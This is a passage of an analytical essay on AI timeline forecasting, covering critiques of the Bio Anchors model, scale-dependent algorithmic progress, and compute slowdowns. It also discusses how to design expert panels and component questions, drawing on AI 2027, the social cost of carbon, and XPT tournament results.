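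Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful. His main defense, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, is that the report only needs to find limits that the requirement probably lies between, not the requirement itself.

There is some evidence for both limits. The lower limit comes from the training runs developers have already tried, and it rises whenever a larger run fails to produce a transformative system. Cotra supports the upper limit by comparing machine learning with evolution. The whole AlphaStar training run used less computation than the ancestral animals performed in one second, yet AlphaStar's abilities were well beyond those of the earliest animals with neurons. Evolution was also inefficient, since population sizes depended on food supply and survival was a noisy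 signal of ability. Cotra concluded that a training run the size of evolution, or smaller, had about a 90% chance of being enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 14 orders of magnitude between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP. If effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, it covers 0.4 of an order of magnitude annually, and the chance of reaching the threshold is about 2.8% each year. If it grows tenfold, the chance is about 7%. So someone who knows only the threshold's limits can still say something useful about dates, and most of the information comes from the growth rates.

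However, this only works if the limits are right and computation is the right thing to measure. It also doesn't justify the particular weights between the limits, which were Cotra's own judgment and largely determined the median. The agreement among the anchors also adds little support. Alexander points out that four of the six give dates within 20 years of 2050, although the biological quantities behind them differ by up to 17 orders of magnitude. Exponential growth would produce much of that agreement even if the anchors were meaningless.

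The defense therefore succeeds for a rough range of dates and for the argument that transformative AI this century was likely enough to plan for, but it is less convincing for a median of 2052. Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), described the numbers as in flux and many of the inputs as not well pinned down.

Yudkowsky's second objection was to Bio Anchors' assumption that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute required. If the requirement halves every two to three years, he argued, someone using only pre-2017 techniques should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice its compute. Later experiments support him on this example. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2017 training runs, LSTMs needed about 77 times as much compute as a modern transformer, and they cite an earlier estimate of 20 to 50 times.

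The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky, described a similar pattern in chess. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware looks like the more important source of progress. But if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, software looks far more important, because no realistic amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program to that level.

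### Innovations that save more in larger training runs

In the chess example, the size of the algorithmic factor depends on the level of performance, which makes it hard to multiply compute by a single factor. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain from an innovation as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). If the old method uses compute *C*, the new one gets the same result with *C* / *f*(*C*). The usual arithmetic assumes that *f* is a constant, such as 2. Innovations with a constant *f* are scale-invariant, while those whose gain changes with the size of the training run are scale-dependent.

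The gain from a new method depends on scale when the old and new methods improve at different rates as compute grows. Suppose a model's avoidable error is proportional to *C*^−p with the old method and *C*^−q with the new one, where *C* is training compute and *q* is larger than *p*. The new method then reduces the compute needed to match the old method's error at *C* by a factor proportional to *C*^(1 − p/q). If *p* is three quarters of *q*, for instance, this factor becomes ten times larger when *C* is 10,000 times larger.

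*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on past models to estimate that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain this gain by testing the main innovations on small models, but could account for less than a tenfold improvement. Estimates from other papers for the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

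They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. To reach a fairly easy level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. For a harder level it needed 29 times as much. They extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and got the following breakdown:

| Source of gain | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
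| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Innovations whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The second row refers to a correction to earlier advice on using compute. An influential 2020 paper had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, but a 2022 paper showed that they should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The two recipes give similar results for small models but different results for large ones, so the correction became more valuable as training runs grew.

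The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain when measured in logarithms, which is the natural way to divide a product. They still account for most of it if the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes is 25% larger or smaller than measured. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credited the transformer with only about 20% of progress, against 72% here. It modeled progress as a steady trend over time, so gains from making transformers bigger could look like a series of new inventions.

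*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates the confusion with a thought experiment. Suppose developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then invent nothing until 2025, but keep building larger models. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, the standard method will show algorithms improving tenfold over those seven years, or almost 40% a year, even though they did not change.

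Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 may have brought only a 20-fold gain at a fixed budget of 10^16 FLOP, less than hardware improvements would bring in ten years. If developers stopped enlarging their training runs, measured algorithmic progress might fall to roughly that rate. They might also miss good ideas, because an innovation that only helps at large scale looks unimpressive in a small test.

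These figures are uncertain. The largest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and LSTMs might have scaled better if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they did with transformers. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the original 22,000, a gap that Gundlach and colleagues suggest could come from better data, other innovations or errors in the slopes.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, finds scale dependence plausible but doubts that it is the full explanation. Ho noted in early 2026 that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data would explain this more easily than scale dependence would. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Gains like these may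 not depend on ever-larger training runs, although someone has to train the large model first.

### Bias in estimates from past models

Even without scale dependence, it is hard to tell from historical data how much progress came from algorithms and how much from compute. The usual approach is to fit a statistical model to the performance, size and release date of past systems. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this assumes every developer has equally good algorithms in any given year. In reality some are ahead, and their lead may affect how large a training run they choose.

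If the developers with the best algorithms also do the largest runs, their models perform well for both reasons. The statistical model has data on the size of each run but not on the quality of the algorithms, so it attributes too much of the performance to compute and too little to algorithms. The bias goes the other way if developers with better algorithms do smaller runs, which could happen if a company with them can beat its competitors cheaply and sees no reason to spend more. Whitfill considers both possibilities plausible and does not know which is closer to the truth.

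Whitfill simulated the effect using the dataset sizes and dates from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. With stronger correlations, the estimates were off by up to a factor of four. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ from one another, which Whitfill had to assume.

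Real data suggest that the bias could be even larger. In controlled experiments that keep the algorithm the same, the exponent for how fast error falls as training data grows is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the historical data. If selection bias explains the whole difference, the published rate of algorithmic progress is about nine times too high, and a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13%. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two studies differ in many other ways. Ho, the lead author of the study in question, nevertheless described the criticism in the Epoch AI article as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

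Newer estimates are still uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. According to Ho's article, three ways of analyzing these data gave central estimates of factors of 6, 10 and 20 a year.

The bias harms some forecasts more than others. In Whitfill's equations, if the method overestimates the contribution of algorithms, it underestimates that of data by exactly the amount needed to match the historical trend. A forecast of performance will therefore be about right as long as training runs keep growing at the old rate. It will be wrong when that growth changes, which is when people most want a forecast. The errors don't cancel in a model like Bio Anchors, where the threshold is a number of FLOP from an outside source. If such a model overestimates the rate of algorithmic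 progress, its date will be too early even if compute stays on trend.

Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers control the compute or the algorithm. The alternative is to find events that changed developers' access to compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of their algorithms. An export restriction might be one, unless it was aimed at the most advanced companies.

### When compute slows down

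A slowdown in compute could also lead researchers to discover fewer new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how much this would delay AI, using the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months, and developers' compute for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

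The study's authors, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, start from two equations. The first makes the time horizon *Y* depend on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *C*. The second makes improvements in *A* depend on *E*, the compute that researchers use for experiments:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. This rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If *E* stopped growing, *A* would keep improving for a while, but more and more slowly.

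The growth of the time horizon is then:

**growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)**

The number γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Because the time horizon and compute both grew steadily in the past, γ must have been roughly constant. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, so *C* and *E* grow at the same rate, and the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to it. If compute goes from quadrupling each year to doubling, its logarithmic growth rate halves, and the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

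Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models showed some sign of leveling off, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute up to 2030. Under these projections, compute keeps growing at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because AI reaches a given task length at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so more of the progress has to happen after compute slows. If returns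 to compute are diminishing, as the slowdown might suggest, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability would grow from two years to seven.

A forecaster might hear about the slowdown from the compute panel but keep the algorithms panel's old estimate. In a hypothetical example, the growth rate of log compute halves immediately, and AI has to progress from one-hour tasks to tasks that take one working month (167 hours). λ/β is 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that the paper cites.

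| Forecast | Doubling time | Years to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stays on trend | 7 months | 4.3 |
| Compute slows, algorithms stay on trend | 9.4 months | 5.8 |
| Compute and algorithms both slow | 14 months | 8.6 |

The forecaster would expect a delay of a year and a half when the model implies more than four.

The size of this mistake depends on whether algorithmic progress needs more compute or mainly more researchers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also consider a version in which human researchers contribute about two thirds of the research effort and their numbers keep growing. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same figures, the forecaster who left algorithms alone would expect a slowdown of about 34%, so the omission matters much less. It is hard to tell from past data which version is right, because compute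 and research staff grew together. The main model also assumes that AI researchers cannot make rapid progress without additional compute.

A forecaster should also be careful about combining this model, in which more compute helps researchers find better algorithms, with scale dependence, in which larger training runs get more out of existing algorithms. They could both be true, but each would explain why compute and measured efficiency rose together in the past, so fully correcting for both would probably exaggerate the effect of a slowdown.

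### Where to draw the line

This evidence suggests that forecasters can treat the supply of physical compute as a separate component, but shouldn't treat algorithmic progress as a growth rate independent of compute. The algorithms panel should give a conditional forecast for each compute path that the compute panel considers possible. Each path needs to separate experimental compute from training compute, because a company that moves chips from experiments to one huge training run may gain capability this year but make less algorithmic progress later.

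A threshold of "10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods" is an amount of compute that no one could have used in 2020. If algorithmic innovations save more compute at larger scales, the algorithms panel has to estimate the savings at 10^33 FLOP, which small experiments cannot measure directly. The panel therefore needs to know roughly where the threshold panel thinks the answer lies. It may be better to express the threshold as a level of performance, such as a time horizon of one month at 80% reliability, and have one panel estimate how compute and algorithms together lead to it. That avoids converting everything into the FLOP of a past year, although the panel would still have to argue that such performance is enough for the economic or social change in question.

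Some improvements could count as either compute or algorithms, so both panels may include them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, connecting them causes delays that reduce this to 40% until engineers restore it to 60%. The engineers might reasonably report a 1.5-fold gain from better software, but if the compute panel has assumed 60% all along, its forecast already includes that gain. Double counting can also happen when a new chip runs faster with less precise numbers and researchers have to adapt their training methods to that lower precision.

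The instructions for each panel would need to settle at least these points:

| Panel | What to tell it | What it should report |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Whether to count theoretical or actual operations, and at what numerical precision | Training and experimental compute for each year, under two or three spending paths |
| Algorithms | The reference model, the performance measure, the scale of training, and whether better data and training after the initial phase count | Yearly gains for each compute path, including the effect of slower growth in experiments |
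| Threshold | The year whose methods to assume, or the performance test to use, and which amounts of compute developers have already tried | A range with reasons for both ends, and the probability that it lies above the range |

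## Choosing specialists and writing their questions

AI forecasters have rarely convened panels like these, although the best-known models drew on specialists for one or two components. The fullest example of specialists supplying separate parts of one estimate comes from climate economics.

### Where Bio Anchors got its inputs

The estimate of the brain's computation drew on the most expert advice. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, one of Cotra's colleagues at Open Philanthropy, describes consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain.

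Cotra had no such help with algorithmic progress. She wrote, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's paper on image classifiers, which covered six models. She knew of one other systematic study, from 2013, but relied on Paul Christiano's summary of it, in which the compute needed for the same result halved every 13 to 36 months. She then used her own judgment to lengthen the halving time.

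The rate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the weakest input. Astral Codex Ten cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year, while Cotra's figure is about 30% a year. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 4,000. After his many consultations, Carlsmith gave a range for the brain that spans a factor of 10,000.

Cotra did not consult specialists on hardware prices either. Hadshar quotes her in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* as saying that "talking to a hardware expert could easily change my mind". She knew the semiconductor industry made detailed forecasts of cost-efficiency but had not read them. In 2022 she made three corrections. A newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, big companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using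 about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Together these raise the compute per dollar by a factor of roughly 6 to 14. Someone who bought chips for a large developer could presumably have told her about the discount in 2020.

Cotra based her spending forecast on company finances. The leading technology companies held $50–100 billion in cash, had market values close to $1 trillion, and could perhaps borrow up to half of that. A project's total cost might be 2 to 10 times the cost of its final training run, so she thought a company might spend about $100 billion on that run by 2040. She based the ceiling of 1% of GDP on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

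The research group Ought worked with Cotra to connect the model to Elicit, Ought's forecasting platform, so readers could see other people's forecasts for the parameters. But nobody else took responsibility for a component. Anyone recruiting specialists for a similar model should first work out how many years each input could shift the forecast date. By that measure, algorithmic progress deserved at least as much expert attention as the brain.

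### How AI 2027 divided the work

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes how AI might become superhuman at coding in 2027 and then advance rapidly. The project wrote separate supplements for the main forecasts behind the story.

Romeo Dean, who specializes in AI chips, wrote the compute supplement alone. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimates how many chips manufacturers can produce given supply chain bottlenecks, how companies will divide them, and what they will use them for. The unit throughout is the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. According to AI 2027's *Research* page, this supplement supports the scenario's claims that developers will train AI with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute and run hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants by 2027.

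Other forecasters can reuse a component like this. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's work for its projection of global AI compute. That saves effort, but a mistake in Dean's figures could affect both projects.

Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch wrote the timelines supplement. They forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder". *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* defines this partly as the company being able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding involved in AI research at 30 times the speed. Jurkovic's median date was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033. All three are later than the scenario's date, though 2027 was among the most likely years in every forecast the models produced.

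The takeoff supplement, which covers how quickly AI would improve after that milestone, drew partly on a survey. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI 2027*, the project asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI assistants but no additional compute, and most expected it to go somewhat faster. The survey put a component question to people who know the work, although they had to imagine assistants they had never used.

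FutureSearch also gave independent forecasts for takeoff and for AI companies' revenue, according to AI 2027. Its forecasters were generalists who gave second opinions on several components rather than taking charge of one. The team was Schwarz, two full-time forecasters and two contractors, according to Schwarz in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. Their main contribution was to show that careful people with the same material could differ by five years on one milestone. Compute had a specialist, Dean, but AI 2027 does not credit FutureSearch with a compute forecast, so readers have less idea how far another expert would have disagreed.

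### The social cost of carbon as a working precedent

In 2022, a team led by Kevin Rennert of Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, and David Anthoff of the University of California, Berkeley, completed a model based on the National Academies' 2017 plan for estimating the social cost of carbon. The table shows how *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) obtained each part of the model.

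| Part | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Population | A statistical model that extends the United Nations' method to the year 2300, revised after nine demographers reviewed early results |
| Economic growth | A statistical model of income per person in each country, with probabilities adjusted to match a survey of experts on long-run growth |
| Emissions | A survey of experts in socioeconomic projections and climate policy |
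| Climate | Existing models of temperature and sea level, including 2,237 sets of parameters for the temperature model |
| Damages | Published research on agriculture, deaths related to temperature, energy use and sea-level rise |
| Discounting | A rate that depends on economic growth and starts near 2%, based on research on interest rates and a survey of economists |

The emissions survey is the part most worth copying. A richer world may emit more carbon, so forecasting growth and emissions separately could produce combinations that no expert believes. The researchers therefore asked the experts for ranges and also asked how their answers would change if the economy grew faster or slower. An algorithms panel could likewise say how its forecasts would change with more or less compute.

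Rennert and colleagues joined the parts by running the model 10,000 times. Each run used one set of paths for population, growth and emissions, and one set of values for the uncertain climate and damage parameters. The model calculated how much additional damage a small pulse of carbon dioxide in 2020 would cause under those conditions and converted it to a present value. 90% of the estimates were between $44 and $413 per metric ton, and the mean was $185, compared with the $51 the US government was using at the time.

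Because the parts were separate, the researchers could replace them in stages and see what changed the answer. They started from DICE, an older model that gave $44:

| Change | Mean estimate after the change |
|---|---|
| New population, growth, emissions and climate projections, and a 3% discount rate linked to growth | $59 |
| New damage estimates | $80 |
| Discount rate of 2% instead of 3% | $185 |

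The lower discount rate accounts for about three quarters of the dollar increase. That share depends partly on the order of the steps, since the new damage estimates would have added more than $21 if the discount rate had already been 2%. Even so, the discount rate changed the total more than most of the specialists' work did.

Readers can also see how uncertain each damage estimate is. Temperature-related deaths contribute $90 on average, with a 90% range of $39 to $165, while agriculture contributes $84, with a range of –$23 to $263. Research on crops would therefore probably narrow the total's range more than research on mortality.

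Damage estimates from two groups can differ in ways that one group's range leaves out. When Rennert and colleagues tried two alternatives to their own damage estimates, the mean changed by between –18% and +11%. A draft report by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2022) also gives results for three damage modules.

The precedent shows that a large group can divide such a calculation and put it back together, but not that the answer is accurate, since nobody can observe the social cost of carbon. The model's builders were also close to the people who designed the plan. Sustainable Brands' *Study Finds Social Cost of Carbon More Than Triple the Current Federal Estimate* reports that Richard Newell, one of the model's authors, had co-chaired the National Academies committee.

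### Writing a component question

A component question should pass the clarity test, meaning that people could measure its answer without arguing about what it meant. Barons, Wright and Smith, in *Eliciting Probabilistic Judgements for Integrating Decision Support Systems*, give an example from a British project on food poverty. "The number whose quality of diet was low" fails the test. A clearer question asks for the number of people whom certain hospitals treat for diagnoses that mention malnutrition, in a given region and year. It covers less, because many people eat badly without going to a hospital. Barons and colleagues recommend returning to the questions several times, since the group often sees what it should measure only after discussing how the system works.

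Forecasts of Bio Anchors' inputs show how much definitions matter. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people answered forecasting questions about threats to humanity. They included experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Hadshar later compared the superforecasters' median answers on compute and algorithms with Cotra's inputs.

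| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | How the questions or approaches differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | Cotra used large buyers' prices, the tournament used retail prices |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | Cotra included efficiency gains specific to machine learning |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Cotra expected the largest run to be secret, a possibility the superforecasters did not discuss |
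| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | Cotra worked back from what companies could afford, many superforecasters multiplied current costs |
| Halving time of the compute required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | Cotra meant transformative AI, the tournament asked about image classification |

Cotra and the superforecasters disagreed about spending, but part of the gap in FLOP per dollar comes from the discount that large buyers get. If one panel reports spending and another reports retail prices, combining their answers will understate compute by a factor of two to three. Each linking variable therefore needs a definition that both panels have accepted.

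The dates in a question must also match how the model uses the answer. The tournament asked about algorithmic progress only up to 2030, so Hadshar had to extend the implied rate to 2100. Asking for estimates at two or three dates, including one near the end of the period that matters, avoids this extrapolation.

A panel should report quantiles as well as a best guess. The XPT asked for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A forecaster's 95th percentile is the value they think the truth has only a 5% chance of exceeding. If readers have only a separate range for each question, they can easily combine the ranges badly. Hadshar's most aggressive case sets all three questions to their extreme percentiles at once, and Hadshar treats the span between this and the most conservative case as equivalent to a 90% interval. If the three quantities were independent, all three would be that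 extreme in the aggressive direction in only 1 in 8,000 cases.

Finally, the question has to specify what the panel should assume. The main chart in Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), *Timelines Forecast*, assumes no major catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains. The paper's median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033 do allow somewhat for outside influences such as geopolitics. The emissions experts in the carbon study had to allow for their own uncertainty about climate policy. Either approach can work, but if one panel allows for a war over Taiwan and a later adjustment does too, the forecast counts the war twice.

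These invented questions apply the same rules to the four AI components:

| Component | Poor question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Compute supply | How much compute will AI companies have in 2030? | How many FLOP will the largest training run completed in 2030 perform, counting operations actually carried out at any precision? Assume that no government limits the size of training runs. |
| Algorithmic progress | How fast will algorithms improve? | By what factor will the training FLOP needed to match a named 2026 model's time horizon fall between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030? Count gains from better data. Answer once for experimental compute that doubles every year and once for experimental compute that stays at its 2026 level. |
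| Capability threshold | How smart must AI be to do most jobs? | Independent judges hold 500 paid office projects that no developer has seen. When an AI system first completes half of them to a professional's standard, what will its time horizon be at 80% success? Also give the probability that no system does so by the end of 2040. |
| Economic effects | What will AGI do to the economy? | Suppose that AI able to complete half of those projects goes on sale on January 1, 2031, for less than a professional charges. By what percentage will real US GDP in 2035 exceed real GDP in 2030? |

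The compute and algorithms panels report FLOP and efficiency, while the threshold panel reports a time horizon, so somebody still has to estimate how the time horizon rises with effective compute. If the organizers do not assign that question to a panel, the person who writes the code will choose the answer.

Small changes in wording can also produce very different forecasts of the final outcome. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. Hadshar reports that they gave only a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, and 3.75% for transformative AI, which the survey defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. They also gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which is lower than their figure for 2070 despite the extra 30 years. No individual could consistently hold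 both views, but some superforecasters skipped the final survey, so different people may have answered the two questions.

### Whether panels should see the total

A forecaster who can see the total can adjust the inputs until it looks reasonable, without being dishonest or even noticing. Suppose the 6-year wait in the earlier invented example seems too short. The forecaster can lower compute growth from 4 times a year to 3, lower algorithmic progress from 2.5 times a year to 2, and raise the gap from a million-fold to ten million-fold. Each change is easy to defend, and together they make the wait 9 years. Separate panels that cannot see the total cannot coordinate such changes.

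However, specialists' existing beliefs about AI can still affect their answers when the total is hidden. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on AI tests. The article notes that the two need not go together, because someone could expect high scores and still think the tests are weak evidence about human-level AI. The pattern does not prove bias, since the same evidence can reasonably affect both forecasts. But an algorithms panel of people who expect human-level AI soon will probably predict faster progress even if nobody shows them a date.

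Secrecy also doesn't affect the choices the organizers make themselves. In the carbon study, the experts on emissions and growth could hardly have aimed for a particular social cost. But the team that chose a 2% discount rate knew how strongly that rate affects the answer, although it could cite interest rates and a survey of economists in support. In an AI forecast, the equivalent choice might be how to weight different capability thresholds.

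The main drawback of hiding the total is that panelists cannot notice when it is absurd. Cotra discounted small training requirements because companies could already afford them, but a panel that knew only about brains would have had no reason to do so. An absurd total often reveals a misunderstanding about units or conditions that looks harmless in each component.

When Hadshar put the XPT superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, it gave a 35% chance of having enough compute for transformative AI by 2070, with a median date of about 2090. The superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. Someone who favors hiding the total could argue that seeing the model's result would have led the superforecasters to lower their inputs to match their direct answer, while someone who opposes hiding it could argue that they would have found a real mistake.

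The comparison cannot settle this, because the superforecasters never estimated the training requirement. Hadshar thinks they would probably have rejected Cotra's estimate. They may also have thought that enough compute for transformative AI would not lead to 15% growth. In either case, the conflict comes from parts of the argument that nobody asked them about, so they had no opportunity to explain it.

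A reasonable compromise is to have each panel submit its estimate and reasoning before anyone calculates the total, then show the total to everyone. A panel may then revise its estimate if it finds a problem with its own component, such as a wrong unit or a misunderstood condition, but not because the date seems too early or late. If a panel rejects the total but finds nothing wrong with its own component, it should say which other component it doubts. Publishing both rounds lets readers see how much the total influenced the estimates.

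### Specialists and skilled generalists

The XPT gives the best available evidence on whether specialists forecast such components better than skilled generalists. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

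The experts did better on AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

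Both groups expected too little progress, but the experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, on average, which suggests an advantage for specialists. Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, however. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

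In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, and they were right about AI and wrong about climate technology. They may have done better on AI because they knew more, or because their optimism about their own field happened to suit the period. We can't tell which from a handful of questions, all from years when AI improved unusually fast.

Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the rule. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Still, physical compute also has a long trend, so a compute panel should have to explain any departure from it.

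None of this tests specialists on Bio Anchors' own inputs. Only five or six AI experts answered questions about those inputs, compared with 31 or 32 superforecasters, and Hadshar considered that too few to analyze. Including experts on other risks, such as nuclear war, raised the number to between 14 and 21. This larger group's answers tended to be about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but that doesn't show they were more accurate. The tournament had no question about the training requirement, so it offers no comparison for the capability threshold.

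The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel may eventually provide better evidence, because it puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public in repeated surveys. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth round, which asked about METR's time horizons and the arrival of AGI. Forecasts of time horizons are useful because they can be checked against events within a few years. For economic effects, a 2026 survey of economists and AI experts shows what each group expects, but not yet which is more accurate.

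Barons and colleagues argue that a group should hand a component to a panel only if everyone agrees on who the experts are and is willing to adopt their beliefs. That may be realistic for AI chips, but it isn't for the capability threshold. There, the organizers would do better to ask specialists and skilled generalists the same question and publish the two distributions side by side.

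## Asking for economic effects at a given level of AI capability

Forecasting economic growth requires judging both how capable AI will become and how that will affect the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated these judgments in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They described three levels of capability that AI might reach by the end of 2030, then asked people how likely each level was and how fast the US economy would grow in each case. The same people also forecast growth directly, which allows a comparison with the forecast implied by their separate answers.

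The participants were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and the survey took eight hours on average. Every group answered both parts, so the study did not assign capability to AI specialists and growth to economists, but the published results are detailed enough to estimate the result of doing so.

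Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and continent. This lowered the economists' median growth forecast under the fastest scenario from 3.5% to 3.3%, and left their direct forecast at 2.5%.

### Three levels of capability in 2030

The full descriptions run to several paragraphs each. These examples give an idea of the differences:

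| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half the jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all jobs that take up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories with human assistants make rapid but incremental advances | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
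| Household robots | Robots load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do it in any US home as fast as most people | Robots do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

AI counts as having a capability if it performs the task about as reliably as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay for the same time. The scenarios don't cover adoption. Regulation, social norms or the difficulty of reorganizing a business could delay the use of a system that already exists, and participants had to allow for this when they forecast growth. Under this design, the economic forecaster is therefore responsible for estimating the adoption period.

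The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the scenarios and its median forecast of annual growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030.

| Group | Chance of slow / moderate / rapid | Growth if slow / moderate / rapid | Direct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% / 47.4% / 14.0% | 2.0% / 2.6% / 3.3% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 38.1% / 45.9% / 16.1% | 2.3% / 3.0% / 3.7% | 2.5% |
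| Superforecasters | 45.0% / 42.4% / 12.6% | 2.2% / 2.6% / 3.7% | 2.5% |
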